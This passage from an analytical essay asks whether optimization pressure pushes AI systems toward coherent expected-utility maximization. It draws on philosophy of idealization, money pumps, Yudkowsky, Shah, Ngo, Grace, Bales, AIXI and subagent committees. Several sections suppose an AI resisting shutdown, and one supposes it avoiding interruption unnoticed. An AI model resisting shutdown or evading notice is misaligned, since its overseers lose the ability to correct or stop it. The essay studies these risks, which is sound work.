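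Norton makes the remaining shape, an ellipsoid, by stretching a sphere of radius 1 in one direction into an ever longer cigar. It turns into the same infinite cylinder as the capsule does, but its ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36, while the cylinder's ratio is 2. The cigar tapers over its whole length, so making it longer never gives it the proportions of a cylinder.

The capsule and the cigar have the same limit system but different limit values. Knowing only that an object is growing into an infinite cylinder, we can't tell whether its ratio is near 2 or near 2.36. Arguing from the endpoint alone has the same problem for AI systems. Even if training and competition both pushed them toward the same idealized maximizer, they could differ from it, and from each other, in ways that never disappear. Ruling this out requires examining the systems as they approach the limit.

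A limit system can also do things that no member of the series can. Norton describes a row of weights joined by springs, all at rest. A finite row stays at rest until something disturbs it, but the equations of motion allow an infinite row to start moving spontaneously, with energy that has no source. When physicists run into such a conflict, they add conditions to the infinite system until it behaves like the finite ones. Norton concludes that finite systems control infinite systems.

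Convergence can also be uneven. Norton uses the curve (x/L)²ⁿ, where L is a fixed distance, as a toy version of the sharp changes that physicists associate with boiling and freezing. The curve is smooth for every finite n, but in the limit it is 0 everywhere below L and jumps at L. At x = 0.9L, the curve falls to 0.12 when n is 10 and to less than a billionth when n is 100. At 0.99L, it is still at 0.82 when n is 10 and 0.13 when n is 100. An AI system might likewise become almost ideal in ordinary situations long before it does so in rare ones. The backgammon program TD-Gammon may be an example.

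Norton thinks that physicists could often do without the limit system. To know that a limit is regular, they have to know the limit value, and once they know that, the limit system adds nothing. This is a problem for the limiting-case defense, because we can't be sure that the maximizer is a good guide until we have shown how AI systems' behavior changes under growing optimization pressure, and by then we already have the result and don't need the maximizer. The best reply is probably Turner's practical one, that theorems about the optimum are easier to prove. A theorem about the maximizer can suggest what to look for in real systems, but researchers still have to check whether it is there.

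### Setting a parameter to zero and taking a limit

On Norton's view, the idealized maximizer would be at best a convenient way to describe very capable agents. Strevens argues in *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization* that Norton is too strict about such cases.

Some idealizations require only substituting one value for another. To ignore air resistance on a cannonball, a physicist sets the force of the air to zero, and the equations still work. Strevens calls this simple idealization. Taking the limit as air resistance approaches zero would give the same answer, so he considers it showing off. Taking a limit becomes interesting only when the equations break down at the extreme value.

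His example is genetic drift, which is chance changes in how common a gene is, such as when a few of its carriers die in accidents. Biologists often want a model without drift, but their models have no number for drift that they could set to zero. Instead they assume an infinite population, because chance matters less in larger populations. Suppose that natural selection makes 60% the expected share of some variant in the next generation, and that each individual independently has a 60% chance of carrying it. In a population of 10, the actual share will typically miss 60% by about 15 percentage points. In a population of 1,000, it will typically miss by about 1.5 points, and the gap shrinks toward zero as the population grows.

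An infinite population, however, has no definite share of carriers. If there are infinitely many carriers and infinitely many non-carriers, we can line them up alternately, so that half are carriers, or put two carriers before each non-carrier, so that two thirds are. Neither group runs out, and biology gives no reason to prefer either order. The biologists seem to have a limit value without a limit system, as with the infinite sphere. Norton would conclude that the model without drift is only a handy way to estimate what large finite populations do.

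Strevens replies that the biologists can build the drift-free model without describing an infinite population. They take a model of a population of 10, keep the rule for how shares change from one generation to the next, and delete the number 10. They do the same for populations of 25, 50, 100 and so on. These rules approach a limit, which is a rule under which the share always moves to its expected value. Strevens calls this asymptotic extrapolation. He counts the result as a genuine model that can explain real events, and says that biologists treat it as a model of infinite populations by convention.

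Strevens thinks the convention is useful because scientists can use a conspicuous zero or infinity to show other scientists that the missing factor is irrelevant to what they are explaining. For instance, biologists don't need drift to explain why the sickle-cell gene persists where malaria is common. Two copies of the gene cause a severe disease, but a single copy protects against malaria. On his account, economists who assume that people are perfectly rational are likewise saying that ordinary irrationality doesn't matter to the outcome they are explaining.

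Strevens and Norton agree about how large finite populations behave but disagree about whether the limiting rule counts as a model or is only an aid to calculation. Strevens's view better supports the limiting-case defense. Even if the idea of an agent with unlimited computation turned out to be incoherent, increasingly capable agents could still approach a definite pattern of behavior. But a defender would have to construct the series of such agents and show that it approaches a limit, as biologists can for populations.

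Reasoning from a limit also requires that the factors left out really are irrelevant to the result. A model that assumes an infinite population ignores chance, so it is a poor guide to a population of 10, where chance can easily wipe out an advantageous gene. Someone who models an AI as a perfect maximizer is in effect claiming that its errors and mixed motives don't affect whether it resists shutdown, which critics such as Grace and Ngo doubt.

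### Putting the complications back

McMullin's answer to such doubts would be de-idealization, which means putting left-out features back into a model or otherwise checking how far its falsehoods affect its results. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, studied how economists do this and found that it is rarely a simple reversal of idealization. Scientists often start with a simple model, rather than removing details one by one from a full picture of the world as philosophers tend to imagine, so they have no list of removed details to restore. The details also interact, and factors that are negligible individually may matter when combined. Sometimes the mathematics works only because of the simplification.

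Their main example is utility. Economists who want to use it to compare medical treatments first have to decide what it consists of. One answer is the quality-adjusted life year, which scores a year of life from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). They then have to choose a scale for the states in between, even though equal steps on it may not mean equal differences to patients. They also have to allow for age, nationality and family circumstances, which influence one another. Finally, they have to fit the result to particular patients and a particular health system. Most of this work is new, and very little of it undoes an earlier simplification.

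Knuuttila and Morgan also discuss the economist Frank Knight, who gave his imaginary "rational economic man" perfect knowledge of the present and perfect foresight. Knight came to think that a man who already knows everything has no use for intelligence and is really just a slot machine. A more realistic version would need the ability to reason, which the original never had, as well as some uncertainty. Ngo made nearly the same complaint about AIXI's brute-force search. If Ngo is right, nobody can get from AIXI to a real agent just by reducing its computing power.

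Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, agree that nobody can turn a model back into a complete description of the world, because nobody has one. They think scientists must still check their models. In their looser version of de-idealization, scientists only need to show that a model is close, in the respects that matter for its purpose, to something more realistic, which can contain idealizations of its own.

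Sometimes scientists can do this by varying a parameter. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure P and volume V to its temperature T, with n for the amount of gas and R for a constant. It treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. Johannes van der Waals's equation corrects both falsehoods:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT,

where a stands for the attraction between molecules and b for the space they take up. When a and b are zero, it becomes the ideal gas law. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-liter container, the two equations give pressures within half a percent of each other. If someone squeezes the gas into half a liter, the ideal law's pressure is about 25% too high by van der Waals's equation. Physicists can thus tell where the simple law is safe, although van der Waals's equation still treats molecules as hard spheres.

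Black hole models had no convenient parameter to vary. The first ones assumed perfect symmetry and contained singularities, where general relativity breaks down. Many physicists suspected that the singularities came from the symmetry and that real black holes wouldn't have them. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking then proved that singularities arise under much more general conditions that don't require symmetry. They had to define a singularity somewhat differently, but Luo and Chua think the two definitions have enough in common for the theorems to support the older models.

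Luo and Chua also count comparison with measurements. Bohr's model of hydrogen gave a value close to the measured one for the Rydberg constant, which determines the wavelengths of the atom's spectral lines. This match was a main reason physicists first adopted the model, years before they could correct most of its falsehoods. They later gave it up, so a good match on one property is limited evidence about the others.

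Some philosophers see less need for such checks. Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, argues that departures from the truth help scientists explain and understand, and that those who insist on truth should have to show why it matters. She may be right about explanation, but people use idealized maximizers mainly to predict what AI systems will do, and a prediction is worth little if the model's false assumptions might be producing it. Luo and Chua's standard seems about right for the limiting-case defense. A defender needs to show that the dangerous behavior also appears in something more realistic than a perfect maximizer, but doesn't need a complete description of a future AI.

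### What a limit argument has to specify

Anyone who reasons from a limit should be able to answer four questions:

1. Which parameter is varying, and what stays fixed while it does?
2. Which property of the real system are they trying to infer?
3. Is the limit regular for that property?
4. How far is the real system from the limit, and how large an error does that allow?

For the block on the slope, the parameter is μ, the property is the distance covered, the limit is regular, and the error after 2 seconds is about 0.85 meters when μ is 0.05. The limiting-case defense doesn't have equally clear answers. Optimization pressure isn't a single quantity like μ, since training can intensify while competition doesn't. Defenders also infer several properties, including coherence, resource-gathering and resistance to shutdown, and the limit could be regular for some and singular for others.

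The paperclip machine that lets its operators switch it off an hour early, for instance, scores almost as well as a perfect maximizer but responds differently to shutdown. To judge the size of the error, a defender has to estimate an AI system's distance from the ideal by observing how actual systems behave, because nobody can look it up the way an engineer looks up a coefficient of friction. The defender also has to say how much irrationality or mixed motivation would prevent any resistance to shutdown, as friction above 0.58 keeps the block from sliding.

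## Does optimization pressure make systems more coherent?

Expected utility theory does not imply that machines will conform to it, so the claim that optimization pressure makes systems more coherent needs a mechanism. Defenders usually point to waste. An agent with inconsistent preferences will sometimes give up resources and get nothing in return, and whoever is trying to improve the agent has a reason to fix that.

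### Money pumps

Suppose someone in Berkeley would rather be in San Francisco and pays $50 for a taxi there. In San Francisco, they would rather be in San Jose, so they pay another $50 to go there. In San Jose, they would rather be in Berkeley, so they pay $50 to go back. Every ride seemed worth the fare, but they have spent $150 and are back where they started.

These taxi rides are a money pump, Yudkowsky's variant of an argument that Omohundro presented first. The passenger, who ranks the cities inconsistently, has lost something only if they consistently want money. A tourist who enjoys being driven around the bay might think $150 was a fair price.

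Circular preferences violate transitivity. Violations of independence are harder to notice, and most people commit one in the Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais. Given a choice between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, most people take the certain million. Given a choice between a 10% chance of $1 million and a 9% chance of $5 million, most take the 9% chance. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice requires

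u($1M) > 0.9u($5M).

The second requires 0.09u($5M) > 0.1u($1M), which is the same as

0.9u($5M) > u($1M).

No utility function satisfies both.

Yudkowsky turns this into a loss by adding a switch. Two ten-sided dice will produce a number from 00 to 99. With the switch at A, the person gets $1 million if the number is 90 or higher. With the switch at B, they get $5 million if it is 91 or higher. The switch starts at A, and the person pays a penny to move it to B, because they prefer the 9% chance of the larger prize. Then someone rolls the die for the first digit. If it shows a 9, A is certain to pay $1 million and B has a 90% chance of paying $5 million, so the person pays another penny to move the switch back. If it shows anything else, neither setting pays. Compared with leaving the switch at A, the person loses two pennies in the first case and one in the second.

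Decision theorists call such behavior a dominated strategy. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) defines this as a strategy that is worse than some alternative in at least one respect that the agent cares about and better in none. The loss gives the agent a reason to change something, but the agent could avoid this particular loss without changing its preferences. If it foresaw that it would switch back after a 9, it would keep its first penny, and such foresight may be the easiest change to make.

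### Yudkowsky's argument

In 2015, Yudkowsky used these examples to argue that powerful AI will look rational to us. He made the argument in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a page on Arbital, a reference site about mathematics and AI alignment. The page starts from the theorems behind the taxi and the switch, which he says show that an agent will accept some loss of this kind if no consistent probabilities and utilities fit its choices.

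He then argues that strong, general optimization pressure removes behavior that is visibly worse than an easily found alternative. This doesn't require anyone to know the theorems. A programmer only has to see that the AI keeps spending money on circular taxi rides. A reinforcement learning algorithm will reinforce other behavior if the rides lower the reward, and an agent with its own goals may notice that it has lost $150.

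Yudkowsky doesn't predict perfect coherence, because it would take too much computation. In his example, an AI is asked how probable a hard theorem is. It may see no way to prove the theorem and answer, say, 30%. Someone then asks how probable it is that the theorem and a lemma (an intermediate result that helps to prove it) are both true. The lemma might suggest a proof, and the AI might answer 60%. The two answers are incoherent, because the theorem must be at least as probable as the theorem and the lemma together. To avoid this mistake, the AI would have to think of every useful lemma in advance.

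Yudkowsky therefore bases the practical conclusion on a comparison with humans. If people can predict that an AI will make some incoherent choice, a sufficiently advanced AI can predict it too. If the mistake is large enough for people to care about, the AI also has reason to fix it. People should therefore expect to be unable to predict any large violation of coherence.

This conclusion is about how the AI looks to humans. A chess beginner can't find the mistakes in a grandmaster's game, but a strong chess program often can. Similarly, an AI might seem flawless to people while falling well short of the ideal. That would still make it hard to defeat a hostile AI by exploiting its irrationality. But the limiting-case defense needs a stronger conclusion, because it uses the ideal to predict what the AI will do.

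### The loopholes

Yudkowsky acknowledged ways his argument could fail. One is that some kind of optimization pressure might produce an advanced agent without removing a particular kind of incoherence. Training a network to predict human writing could be an example, since the network does better if it reproduces people's inconsistencies, including their answers to the Allais paradox. Yudkowsky added that the agent's attempts to improve itself would also have to leave the incoherence in place.

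Some incoherence might also persist because it does the agent no harm, so fixing it isn't worth even a tiny amount of computation. This exception probably offers little protection. An agent that wants only paperclips but accepts shutdown in the opening example gives up 5,900 expected paperclips, a large loss by its own standards.

Arbital also allows that the huge range of possible minds probably includes some that are highly optimized and still don't reason in the standard way. There could even be something better than probability theory and decision theory that humans haven't discovered. This possibility would be hard to plan around, because people could predict a specific incoherence only if they knew the better theory and it recommended something like riding in circles.

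A powerful agent might also avoid strong, general optimization pressure if someone created it by running known algorithms with an enormous amount of computing power, then prevented it from modifying itself or building other agents. In Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, Yudkowsky argues that this is unlikely for any agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival, because the practical ways of making such an agent tend to involve that pressure, and an agent that escaped it would probably later optimize itself. He puts the probability that such agents will have been under this kind of pressure at 75%.

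The 75% estimate leaves a one-in-four chance that the argument doesn't apply to the agents that matter. Shah said that on his reading he would have given the claim more than 95%, because nobody is going to stumble on a powerful agent by accident. But he couldn't make sense of the exception, because known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, are already highly optimized. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as strong and general pressure, and the 75% is hard to use until someone settles that. AI developers today do apply large amounts of computing power to well-known algorithms, but they use it for training, which also selects for results.

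Yudkowsky thought that a safe way of building AI shouldn't depend on the AI becoming coherent, unless developers had a further safeguard in case it didn't.

### A taste for going in circles

In 2018, Shah objected that coherence alone doesn't predict any behavior. He pointed out that any agent can be described as a maximizer in the same way as Grace's tidying robot, by assigning a utility of 1 to whatever the agent would in fact do and 0 to anything else. Even a robot that twitches at random then counts as a perfect maximizer. So does the taxi passenger, who may want a day that takes them from Berkeley to San Francisco, then to San Jose and home.

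Shah was criticizing the specific argument that a superintelligent AI must be rational, so it satisfies the axioms and maximizes expected utility, and will therefore seek resources and kill everyone. He asked people to imagine a world without chance, in which the AI can foresee exactly what will happen. The axioms are mostly about gambles, so in that world they require little more than transitivity. The AI would presumably be just as dangerous there, but it would be very odd if transitivity were enough to show that it was dangerous.

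The missing premise is that the AI cares about something ordinary, such as what the world will be like next year. Shah thought the argument was fine with that premise added. He also thought people were likely to build AI of this kind, but he based this on what people want from AI rather than on the theorems.

Ngo took the objection further in 2019 by asking what it would mean for a real agent to be coherent over time. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about hypothetical choices at a single moment, between lotteries with known odds. Anyone who applies it to actual behavior has to decide what the agent's preferences are about. If they are about entire histories of the world, Shah's trick makes every sequence of actions coherent. Preferences about states, meaning snapshots of the world at one time, make it possible to call the taxi passenger irrational, but they exclude some reasonable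 goals. Ngo's example is a writer who wants at least one person to read her book in each of the next thousand years, which can't be judged from any single snapshot.

Ngo argued that even if preferences are over snapshots, the passenger's choices need not be incoherent. The passenger never returns to quite the same state, because they come back older and with new memories. People ignore such differences, but no axiom requires an AI to ignore them. Observers also don't know the agent's beliefs, and almost any action makes sense given strange enough beliefs. Ngo concluded that formal coherence was useless for predicting real behavior. He preferred to talk about whether a system is goal-directed, an admittedly vague notion.

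As a repair, a reader of Ngo's post suggested counting two histories as the same outcome if no optimizer in our world, whether a developer or natural selection, is likely to favor one over the other. Nobody would train a robot to produce one exact sequence of random twitches, so we would exclude any utility function that singles out that sequence. Ngo replied that this brings in facts about which goals to expect, and that once we have those facts, coherence arguments don't help much.

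The repair gives the pressure premise some content, but all of it comes from what the pressure rewards. A defender of Yudkowsky's argument later made this point about reinforcement learning, saying that training that grades later results will penalize both trading in circles and any preference for histories full of circular trades. Another commenter agreed and added that this supplies Shah's missing premise, since the AI cares about outcomes because people trained it on outcomes. The claim that pressure makes AI coherent in a dangerous way is therefore only as strong as our evidence about how training affects goals.

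### A force toward coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that a coherent agent could do anything, but still thinks coherence is relevant. People who worry about AI want to know what it will probably do, and pressure toward coherence could make some behavior much more likely without making any behavior impossible.

She also objects to judging coherence from behavior alone. In one of her examples, two couples sit in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably resolve their argument and drive off. An AI with conflicting internal preferences is similarly under pressure to change, even if someone could invent a utility function that fits everything it has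 done so far.

Grace describes an assistant that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't go to the classes. The assistant may have wanted this outcome, but more likely it wants its user to have a good membership and to keep their money, and weighs these wishes differently each time. If so, it is giving away money that it would rather the user kept.

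Grace sees three main routes by which such losses could make systems more coherent:

1. Self-reform: the agent has a reason to fix its own preferences.
2. Selection by makers: the people or processes that produce the agent have a reason to make it more coherent.
3. Competition: coherent agents have an advantage over incoherent ones.

Grace works out only self-reform in detail and expects the other routes to be similar. She guesses that a reformed agent will resemble the original but with fewer conflicts. An agent that gives anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one will probably settle on an exchange rate of about 12. It is much less likely to start valuing some intricate sequence of trades, or something unrelated to the balls. She also expects it to waste less effort. A company that alternates between three chief executives with different plans makes little progress on any of them,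 and an agent that stops undoing its own work will similarly get more of what it wants. So she expects the force toward coherence to make agents more goal-directed too, and at least slightly more dangerous.

Grace doesn't know how strong the force is. Humans still fail the Allais test after hundreds of thousands of years, although she notes that well-designed machines have overtaken human evolution before. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary Grace also wrote, lists the conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences. The realistic chance of a loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority, and the agent must respond to the loss by becoming more coherent. A passenger who notices the missing $150 could instead conclude that losing $150 must be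 good, since it was the price of three worthwhile rides. According to the summary, the force may often be too weak to matter.

In the comments under Grace's post, Shah explained that he had never meant to deny such a force. He and Grace agreed to distinguish weak goals from strong ones. A system has weak goals if it has some drive toward something at least some of the time, and strong goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Both thought that waste gives a system with weak goals a reason to develop strong ones. Shah doubted the earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals, and questioned whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about anything. They also agreed that the force is probably absent in systems without goals, and that nobody knows whether it becomes substantial as soon as a system has weak goals or only when it is already close to a maximizer.

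The second possibility would weaken the limiting-case defense. If the pull toward coherence is strong only near the ideal, systems that start far from it may never reach it, and we could infer little about what training will produce from the stability of maximizers.

Ngo complained that Grace hadn't explained what it means for a real agent to maximize expected utility. He compared utility to health points in computer games, where characters die when their points run out. Someone could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always better. Real people also die if they take too much damage, but it doesn't follow that they have health points. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that a theorem showing how to rank emergency patients by health points would be a huge advance, even if nobody could define damage precisely. Ngo agreed that it might help doctors decide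 whom to treat first, but he didn't want anyone to design an artificial liver by maximizing its health points.

Ngo's analogy is a weaker objection to the limiting-case defense than to proposals for designing AI around utility functions, because the defense uses utility for prediction, which is closer to ranking patients than to designing livers. But doctors can examine their patients, whereas researchers have only recently begun to measure how coherent language models are, and Grace relied on an intuitive idea of what a system's internal preferences would be.

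### Exploitation and its price

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales rejects every part of a simple version of the argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will act as if it maximizes expected utility. This version has two premises: other agents can exploit anyone who violates the axioms of expected utility theory, and AGI won't be exploitable. By AGI, Bales means AI at least roughly comparable to humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. He adds that the argument's conclusion is worth having only if it helps people predict what AGI will do.

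Bales finds no money pump for continuity. Suppose someone wants a better job but refuses any gamble that carries even the slightest risk of prison. They might pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of prison, and just as much to remove a risk of one in a trillion. They get something for the penny each time, so there is no guaranteed loss, though the second payment may seem excessive. Bales suspects that money pumps do work for the other axioms, although Thornley disagrees about completeness. The lack of a money pump for continuity may not be a serious problem. Bales suggests that we could keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, as long as we remember that we made it.

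His doubts about whether AGI would avoid exploitation go deeper. Companies face intense competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when every director is consistent. Suppose three directors rank plans X, Y and Z, from best to worst, as follows:

| Director | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
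| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A three-member board can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Rivals could in principle exploit this cycle, but companies still let their boards vote. Either the exploitation rarely happens or voting has benefits that outweigh it. The same goes for democracies, whose preferences change whenever a different party wins.

Greater intelligence might even make a system less coherent. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. This may be because a more intelligent agent notices finer differences between outcomes and forms preferences about them, so it has more preferences to keep consistent. He presents these points only as suggestive, which seems right. A board, for instance, consists of several people with different aims, so it may be a poor guide to a single AI.

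Bales then weighs the benefits of being unexploitable against the drawbacks. A money pump does damage only if someone actually runs it, which requires knowing about the agent's inconsistent preferences and being able to offer the right trades. Consistency also doesn't protect against the usual ways people exploit one another, such as fraud, threats and superior knowledge of the stock market. An hour spent teaching an AI about finance might save it more money than an hour spent making its preferences more consistent. Satisfying the axioms also takes computation.

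Repairing circular preferences can also lead to choices that the original agent considers worse. Suppose the taxi passenger is an AI designing its successor. To break the circle, it has to reverse or drop one of its preferences, so it might make the successor prefer San Jose to Berkeley. The successor would then pay $50 to go from Berkeley to San Jose, while the original AI would pay $50 to go the other way. By the original AI's standards, the successor is spending money to make things worse. The repair isn't necessarily a mistake, but an incoherent agent has no neutral way to add up the gains and losses.

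Bales thinks the disadvantages of full immunity probably outweigh the benefits. He also agrees with Shah that any behavior maximizes some utility function, which bears on whether the conclusion would be informative.

Bales thinks a weaker version of the argument could be right: the risk of exploitation pushes AGI toward expected utility maximization, especially in situations that come up often or in which somebody is likely to exploit it. To get useful predictions from this, people also need evidence about which utility functions AGI will have. They might study the systems that current techniques produce, or argue that simple goals are more likely than complicated ones. Bales suspects that such knowledge may be more useful than the mathematical model. He recommends using expected utility theory alongside other models, including game theory and looser ideas of goal-directedness.

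### How far the pressure goes

As Grace stated the argument she was defending, an advanced AI becomes coherent only up to the point where further coherence isn't worth the effort. That point could be close to the ideal or far from it, depending on how much the AI loses from each inconsistency and how hard it is to fix.

Suppose that finding and fixing an inconsistency takes $1,000 of work. An AI that rides the taxi circle every day loses $150 a day, so the repair pays for itself within a week. The switch costs at most two cents each time, so an AI would have to face it at least 50,000 times before the repair paid for itself. Optimization pressure therefore removes the taxi rides quickly but may never fix the inconsistency over the switch. In general, the pressure weakens as the expensive mistakes disappear, and it stops when the expected loss from each remaining inconsistency is smaller than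 the cost of removing it.

So the limit of this process is a system whose remaining inconsistencies aren't worth fixing. It would be perfectly coherent only if repairs took no resources. Cheaper computation and more capable AI should make repairs easier, which supports the defense. But if Bales is right about finer preferences, more capable AI will also have more inconsistencies to repair, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

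Self-reform is probably strongest for losses that are large and easy for the agent to notice. It can also stop early, however much incoherence is left. One commenter on Grace's post pointed out that an agent might install a simple hack against a particular money pump, which would ease the pressure to reform its preferences. The taxi passenger, for example, could decide never to take more than two rides a day, which would save at least $50 a day but leave the circular preferences unchanged. Bales isn't convinced that AI will modify itself to avoid exploitation in the first place.

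Selection by developers may be the strongest of Grace's routes to coherence, since developers already spend heavily on making their systems more useful. But developers care about their own losses. In one of Grace's examples, an AI consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays. The AI has no conflict to resolve, but its owner has a reason to change it, because it has just paid $15 for a red ball that the owner wouldn't buy for $13. An inconsistency that causes developers no loss gives them no such reason. AI Impacts therefore doubts that coherence adds much to developers' wish for an AI that shares their preferences.

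Developers who saw an AI resist shutdown would usually treat it as a serious defect, and they could train against it. An AI can consistently prefer both to make paperclips and to stop when told to, so removing inconsistencies from its preferences wouldn't make it resist. But developers can select only for what they notice. If shutdown never comes up in training, or if the AI gets more reward when it avoids interruption unnoticed, the same training could produce the resistance they were trying to prevent.

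Competition could remove inconsistencies that would not be worth fixing in a single AI, provided that somebody finds a way to profit from them. Few rivals would bother to discover one agent's preferences to win a few pennies, but developers can run many copies of the same AI, and a money pump that works on one copy may work on all of them. If a million copies each lose two cents at the switch, they lose $20,000 in total, far more than the $1,000 repair would cost. Bales also notes that a rival with access to an AI's source code might find the AI easier to exploit.

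## Is the utility maximizer the only possible endpoint?

Different kinds of optimization pressure have different limits. Developers can give an AI system more human text to imitate, train it harder for reward, run it on more computing power or let it rewrite itself for longer. Of these, only unlimited computing power clearly leads to a maximizer of outcomes in the world, whereas the endpoint premise requires all four to lead to an expected utility maximizer with the dangerous properties.

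### Imitation and reward

A network that perfectly imitated its training data would give each possible next word exactly the probability it has in that data. No other system could get a better prediction score, so the network is a maximizer in a sense. But the score depends only on the next word, so maximizing it doesn't involve choosing words for their effects. A commenter on *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, a 2023 LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer DragonGod, called the utility function of such a predictor "perfectly shallow", because it covers every context but depends only on the next output. The predictor still isn't safe, because if someone asked it to continue a text by a person planning a murder, it would plan the murder as well as that person would.

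The same commenter thought that reinforcement learning constrains a system less, since the reward usually depends on the result and not on how the system reaches it. At the limit, the system earns the highest possible reward in every situation that training covers, but many different policies do that. Suppose training consists of a million tasks and nobody tries to switch the system off during any of them. A policy that would resist shutdown and one that would accept it earn the same reward, so even infinite training on those tasks wouldn't favor one over the other. Some of these policies maximize outcomes everywhere, while others do so only in situations like the training tasks.

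### AIXI

With unlimited computing power, we get AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI doesn't know what world it is in, so it considers every world that a computer program could simulate. It gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), which means that a world with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. It drops the programs that contradict what it has observed so far. Then it scores each plan π by summing over the remaining programs q:

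V(π) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (total reward that π earns in world q).

AIXI takes the first step of the plan with the highest score, observes what happens and calculates again. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher average reward across all the worlds, given these weights. It won't earn the highest possible reward in every world.

AIXI compares actions by all their consequences, so it maximizes outcomes, although the only outcome it values is its own reward signal. No computer can run it. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* also describes a version that can run, AIXItl, which outperforms any other agent with the same limits on computing time t and program length l. Its own computation time is on the order of t × 2^l, and 2^l exceeds 10³⁰ when l is only 100 bits.

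Hutter wrote in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that AIXI is "essentially uniquely defined". But AIXI gives more weight to worlds that shorter programs can describe, and the length of a program depends on the programming language. If the shortest programs in a language describe worlds where one particular action ends all reward forever, AIXI would avoid that action, and so would never discover that it was harmless. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter prove that some languages make AIXI misbehave drastically. They also prove that AIXI can score close to the worst possible result when judged by the weights of a different language, and that any policy a computer can run can score close to the best under some language's weights. So even with unlimited computation, the maximizer depends on the choice of language, and maximizers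 for different languages can behave in completely different ways.

### Unlimited self-revision

An agent that rewrites itself judges each change by the preferences it has at the time, so where it ends up depends on where it starts. DragonGod doubts that such an agent would usually end up maximizing one fixed utility function. Evolution favored friendship and play because they helped animals reproduce, but people value both for their own sake, and how much they value them varies with the situation. DragonGod expects trained AI to have values of this kind, but describes the whole argument as low-confidence speculation.

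One commenter agreed that such an agent would gradually resolve conflicts between the things it cares about most, but said that turning itself into a maximizer in every context would go against its existing preferences. DragonGod asked another commenter whether he would take a pill that made him maximize one simple utility function.

Most people would presumably refuse the pill, but another commenter pointed out that they could still build a maximizer as a separate machine. DragonGod answered that nobody knows how to design a capable one, because people get capable AI only through search processes such as training. The commenter replied that people can always put a capable mind inside a loop that evaluates plans by a fixed goal. The result might be inefficient, and a very bad idea for most goals, but determined people could improve it.

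The commenter is probably right that somebody could eventually build a maximizer on purpose. But the limiting-case defense is about what happens to systems in general under pressure, and one such maximizer, however dangerous, wouldn't show that other systems were turning into maximizers.

### A committee with vetoes

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth suggested a rival endpoint, a system that works like a committee whose members must all agree to any change. He argued that such a system can be impossible to exploit without having a utility function.

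His later post with David Lorell, *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), has a good example. John and David share a pizza and will swap it for another only if both prefer the new topping. These are their utilities for three of the toppings:

| Member | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The committee prefers pepperoni to mushroom, since both members do. But it won't swap mushroom for anchovy, because John objects, or anchovy for mushroom, because David does. The two members also block each other over anchovy and pepperoni. If we treated each standoff as a tie, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then be tied as well, but the committee prefers pepperoni, so no utility function fits its preferences.

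Still, nobody can run a money pump on this committee. Every swap it accepts makes both members better off, so no series of swaps can lead back to where it started. Wentworth argued that such a committee, with enough members, can represent any preferences that don't run in a circle.

Wentworth thought markets were a real example of a system that is closer to a group of negotiating subagents than to a single maximizer. Whether a market accepts a trade depends on which traders have become rich, so two markets with the same prices can respond differently because of their histories. Competition removes chances to make free money from a market, but it usually doesn't penalize a market for depending on its past. He guessed that the human mind is also closer to such a group than to a single maximizer.

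### Bargaining away the vetoes

Soares disagreed. He accepted that many existing systems can't be money-pumped and have no utility function, but he thought that clever agents who wanted resources would also avoid missing sure gains. John and David's committee misses one when someone offers it anchovy for its mushroom pizza and then pepperoni for the anchovy. It turns down the first swap and keeps the mushroom, although both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

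John and David could agree in advance to drop the vetoes that cause this, but each will agree only if he benefits. Suppose on 20 evenings they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and on another 60 they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. With their vetoes, they refuse every offer, and over the 80 evenings John gets a total utility of 100 and David gets 200. If they accepted every offer, John would get 200 but David would get only 180, so David wouldn't agree.

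Wentworth and Lorell's solution is a lottery. John gives up his veto for certain, and a random draw when they sign decides whether David gives up his, with a one-in-three chance that he does. On average, they now eat anchovy on 60 evenings, as before, and pepperoni on the 20 evenings when they used to eat mushroom. John's expected total rises to 120 and David's to 220.

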